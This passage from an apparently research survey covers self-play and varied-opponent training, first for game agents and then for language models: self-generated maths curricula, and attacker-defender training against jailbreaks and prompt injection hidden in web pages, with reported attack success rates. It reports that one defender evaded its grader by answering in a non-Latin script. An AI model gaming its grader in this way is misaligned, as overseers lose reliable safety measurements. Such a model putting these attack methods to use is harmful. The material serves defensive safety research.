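One of their ablations is relevant to forgetting. They deployed a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training iterations instead of the newest network. After the early part of training, the average was stronger at every checkpoint they compared, by about 65 Elo points on average. They suggest that it may retain responses to opponents the newest network no longer meets. If so, it provides some of the benefit of an archive with almost no extra computation. Fictitious play's guarantee doesn't apply, though, because averaging parameters is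 not the same as averaging policies. The average may also be stronger just because it smooths out noise in training, and the comparison used only direct games between the two versions.

### A race in which variety helped

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) make a case for a mixed league in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained drones to race through gates at up to 22 metres per second, with up to four on the track. The learner raced against its own past checkpoints 75% of the time, with newer ones more likely to be chosen. Otherwise its opponents came from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these flew as fast as possible and could not see other drones. The other 16 had trained in groups, where each drone learned to fly around its particular partners.

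In 64,000 simulated races among policies from all the training methods, drones that had trained only against their own past checkpoints averaged 5.06 seconds per lap and completed about 80% of the race. League-trained drones averaged 4.96 seconds and had the highest completion rate of any method, so the fixed pool made them faster and safer.

When each policy raced only against copies of itself, the two methods were about equal with four drones on the track, at roughly 90% completion. The league did better in more crowded races, although its completion rate was only 56% with eight drones. Averaged over all group sizes, league-trained drones crashed in 23% of cases and drones trained alone in 78%. Geles and colleagues' headline figure of 50% fewer collisions also uses drones trained alone as the baseline, so it overstates what the fixed pool adds to ordinary self-play.

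The test races also favoured the league to some extent, because they included the same kinds of opponent as its fixed pool. Drones that had trained only against themselves had never met a rival that flew straight at them. Training against such rivals is sensible if they will be on the track, but it is different from being ready for an unexpected opponent.

The difference between racing and Stratego may explain much of the disagreement about populations. In a two-player zero-sum game such as Stratego, a designer can use self-play to seek an equilibrium without knowing who the opponents will be. With four racers, equilibrium play no longer protects an agent against everyone. A drone that expects others to give way can crash into one that doesn't, and both lose. The designer has to decide which behaviours the agent should be ready for, and a varied pool of opponents is a direct way to supply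 them.

Geles and colleagues measured speed and safety but not exploitability, and they did not train a drone to make the finished agent crash or lose. In races with a human champion, the league-trained drones completed at least 90% of the race on average. The checkpoint-only drones did not take part, so those races can't be used to judge whether the fixed pool helped.

### What a ladder can reveal

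A ladder can expose a weakness that people find and exploit repeatedly. If someone had found an easy way to beat the Generals.io agent, that player would probably have had a winning record against it, but no opponent with at least ten games in the two months did. Mithraaaa played the same frozen agent 256 times, considerably more games than the professionals played against ROA-Star, and still lost about three quarters of the time.

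The ladder results are weaker evidence about rare strategies. A strategy that beats the agent every time but turns up in only one ladder game in a thousand would have about a 32% chance of never appearing in 1,147 games. If it appeared once, it would be easy to overlook among the agent's 201 losses. The 40 losses to players rated below 80 could be bad luck, or some could come from a weakness that nobody has recognised. All the replays are public, so someone could check.

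A good record also does not put an upper limit on exploitability, since a better attacker may succeed where Niemeijer failed. KataGo was already superhuman when Wang and colleagues' attacker beat it. The Stratego and Generals.io agents may be less vulnerable because they learned to be unpredictable, but this is still a hypothesis about how they would respond to an attack.

Testing this would take little computation. All of Ataraxos's training took the equivalent of 128 days on a single graphics processor, and the Generals.io agent's took 28. Training an attacker against KataGo from scratch took far longer, although on older hardware. Both teams have released their code, so other researchers could retrain either agent, give an attacker several times as much computation as the victim, and repeat the attack on a league-trained agent with the same training budget.

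## Varied opponents in the training of language models

Language models can also train against each other. Sometimes one model writes problems for another to solve, and variety matters because the second model stops improving once the problems repeat. In safety research, one model attacks another so that the second becomes harder to exploit. Researchers use "diversity" to describe variety in both the problems and the attacks, but success with one is not evidence of success with the other, since a model can keep getting better at mathematics without becoming harder to attack.

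### Variety that keeps a model learning

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, trained two copies of the same model without any human-written problems or answers. Each round has two phases:

1. The Challenger learns to write maths problems for a frozen Solver, which answers each problem several times. If $s$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger earns $\min(s,1-s)$.
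2. The Challenger, now frozen, writes a new set of problems. The Solver trains on them, using its own most common answer as the answer key.

The Challenger earns the maximum reward of 0.5 when five of ten answers agree, but only 0.1 when nine agree. Like AlphaStar's $x(1-x)$ weighting, this reward is meant to find opponents of about the right strength. A zero-sum reward would instead encourage the Challenger to write impossible problems.

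An earlier method, R-Zero, adds a penalty for problems that share much of their wording with others in the same batch. With a four-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth.

Li and colleagues found that the wording penalty kept falling while the problems became more repetitive. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the Challenger can return to problems from earlier rounds. It also compares only wording. A problem about chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs shares few words with one about cars and motorcycles, but the same pair of equations solves both.

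R-Diverse has a control for each weakness. To discourage recycling, it stores problems from all earlier rounds in a memory $\mathcal{M}$ and subtracts a further penalty from the Challenger's reward:

$$P(q)=\tfrac12\Big[\max_{e\in\mathcal M}\text{sim}(q,e)-0.5\Big]_+ +\tfrac12\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{e\in\mathcal M}\text{sim}(q,e)-0.25\Big]_+$$

The brackets replace negative values with zero. The first term penalises a near-copy of one old problem, and the second penalises a problem from an area the Challenger has already covered heavily. If a new problem has a similarity of 0.9 to the nearest old problem and 0.35 to the average one, the penalty is 0.25, half the maximum reward for difficulty. Old problems also make up 30% of the Solver's training set.

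The other control changes how the method measures similarity. A coding model turns each problem into a short program with the story removed, and a second model converts the program into a list of numbers for comparison. The chicken and motorcycle problems then look almost identical.

With both controls, the average score rose in every round and reached 52.6 in the fifth. The score was 49.6 without the memory and 50.5 without the comparison of programs. GPT-4o, acting as a strict judge, counted 84% of R-Zero's problems as duplicates of earlier ones by the end, up from 71%. R-Diverse's share fell from 59% to 53%.

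The steady rise is less certain than the difference between the methods. In the fourth round, the average rose only because the score on one competition, AIME 2025, jumped from 6.3 to 16.0, while the average of the other six benchmarks fell. With an eight-billion-parameter model, R-Zero also declined much less, finishing at 53.1 compared with 56.5 for R-Diverse.

The Challenger's problems remained useful despite the pressure to be different. The latest Solver could answer 47% to 51% of each new set, and later sets were harder for the original model. The diversity term also posed limited risk to the final product, because it applied only to the Challenger, which doesn't need to be deployed. However, all these scores measure average ability, and nobody trained a Challenger to find the finished Solver's worst weaknesses.

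### Programs that must beat every earlier winner

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing robustness. It uses the programming game Core War, in which short programs share a simulated computer's memory and compete to crash one another. A language model writes the programs and proposes changes to them, and the simulator determines which program wins. Within each round, a quality-diversity archive preserves programs that behave differently, and the search worked less well without this archive.

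The researchers first evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. As a group, the evolved programs could beat or tie with 283 of them, but the average evolved program did so against only 28%, because each had specialised in beating one opponent.

In the full method, each new program fights all the earlier rounds' winners at once. Across 96 runs, the winners beat or tied with a growing share of 317 human-written programs they had not met in training. One evolved program beat 80% of the human-written ones. Winners from different runs also began to behave alike, although their code stayed different. This convergence roughly fits the spinning-top account of play near the top of a game, but it was weak and visible only across many runs.

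Keeping ten earlier winners as opponents instead of one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%. The old opponents' effect on generality is less clear, because generality also rose in the version where programs trained only against the latest winner. Even that version could reuse old strategies, since every version started each round's search from all the earlier winners.

A program that beats most unseen programs can still be easy to exploit. The researchers searched for a specialist to beat each human-written program and found one for 89% of them. The same search might well find one that beats a finished evolved program too.

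### Attackers and defenders

Safety researchers use similar training against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful help that it should refuse. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to play both sides. Their method, Self-RedTeam, works as follows:

1. As the attacker, the model receives a request and rewrites it. Half the requests are harmful and need a disguise. The others are harmless, and the attacker tries to make them look suspicious.
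2. As the defender, the model sees only the rewritten request and answers it.
3. A separate classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

The defender gains points for a harmless answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses points for doing the reverse. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker receives the opposite of the defender's rewards, plus a bonus for keeping the request's original intent.

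Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game, the defender answers every prompt safely. They assume that a refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores less. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. If any prompt gave a negative score, the attacker would switch to it and push the average below zero, so no prompt can. However, "safe" means rated safe by the scoring model, and a defender that refused everything would also meet this standard.

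The researchers measured attack variety in several ways, including overlap in wording and similarity in meaning. Measured by meaning, self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The researchers also used GPT-4o to sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic 86% of the time, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rare ones, was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 in self-play. Self-play had no diversity term, so this variety came from a defender that kept learning to resist the current attacks.

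The next table shows how often attacks from three test collections succeeded against a 14-billion-parameter model. The last column is the model's win rate against GPT-4o in ordinary conversation.

| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
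| Fixed attacks and chat examples | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and chat examples | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

Self-play alone gave the best protection but made conversation much worse. Adding ordinary chat examples fixed this but made the model somewhat less safe, and it then did no better on DAN than a model trained on fixed attacks. WildJailbreak is not a fully independent test, because the training requests came from the same dataset.

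Liu, Jiang and colleagues also tried attacks that adapt to the model. Against the version with chat examples, an automated method that keeps refining its prompts succeeded 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8%. A method that plans attacks over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) retested a smaller Self-RedTeam model with a different grader. They confirmed large gains on HarmBench and WildJailbreak but found no gain on DAN, where attacks succeeded 36.3% of the time both before and after training.

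They also object to the zero-sum reward. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Their method, AdvGame, uses two separate models and rewards the attacker for making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or the reverse. It reduced the success rate of the prompt-refining attack from 45.0% to 7.2%. An attack that adds unreadable strings of characters still worked 25.3% of the time, though AdvGame's attacker had trained only on natural language.

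### When the attacks become narrow

An attacker's methods can become less varied even as it keeps learning. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained attackers and defenders in alternation and found that the attacks collapsed into a few ways of framing a request. Their best defender cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 18.8% to 4.7%, but on DAN only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suggest that the narrow range of attacks in training may explain the smaller drop on DAN.

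Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that keep the choice of individual words (or parts of words) more random. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. The other stabilised the randomness but left the dominant strategy unchanged. An entropy bonus in a game has a similar limit. They propose rewarding new strategies instead but have not tested this.

Another option is to keep old attackers in training. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) describes ARLAS, a method for agents that use the web, where an attacker can hide instructions in a page. The agent trains against every earlier version of the attacker, much as in fictitious play. According to the project page, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, this is meant to prevent cycles, and the trained agent resisted more attacks and completed more tasks than the original model. That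 comparison doesn't separate the effect of the old attackers from that of the rest of the training.

Some researchers have used PSRO itself. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) builds on it to train attackers. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each best response as a readable program. *COvolve* (2026) applies the method to both agents and the environments that challenge them.

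*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for training against an attacker that learns. The attacker writes whole tasks for an agent that uses tools, including misleading tool descriptions and results. On a separate safety benchmark, attacks succeeded against the original agent 49.1% of the time. Training against a frozen attacker reduced this to 31.0%, and letting the attacker learn reduced it to 22.9%. It fell to 17.8% when the researchers gave more weight to tasks on which the agent's results varied.

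They also paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Those from later stages did better against every opponent, so there was no sign of cycling. But the final attacker succeeded against the final defender 49.8% of the time, nearly three times the rate on the benchmark.

### Imperfect graders and unknown exploitability

In most of these safety experiments, another language model acts as the grader and decides who has won, whereas in Go the rules do. Either side can gain from the grader's mistakes. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to cancel the defender's reward when it answered an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because the defender could otherwise evade the grader without becoming safer.

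Paulus and colleagues measured how much the grader matters by changing one part of AdvGame at a time. The figures are attack success rates.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Grader scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No running average of the models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

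In the full method, the grader judges which of two answers is better. Replacing these comparisons with separate scores did more damage than stopping the attacker from improving. Removing the running average of each model's parameters, which the full method uses to generate training conversations, did even more. A designer with limited time might therefore gain more from a better grader and stable training than from a more varied set of attackers.

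Liu, Jiang and colleagues checked whether their model had only learned to satisfy its classifier. They trained a second version with a different classifier and graded both versions with the original classifier. The second version did better on 8 of 11 safety measures, which is good evidence against that possibility, although the two classifiers could make the same mistakes.

Exact exploitability can be computed in the games that Rudolph and colleagues studied, but not in practice for language models. A prompt of 50 words or word fragments, chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about $10^{235}$ forms. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models and approximate one by training the two sides in turn.

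Average results can also be misleading because real attackers can retry. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. The adaptive methods in these tests are limited because they mostly search for a prompt that works on one request at a time. The closest equivalent of the KataGo test would be to freeze the finished defender, train a new attacker model against it, and check the results with a different grader.
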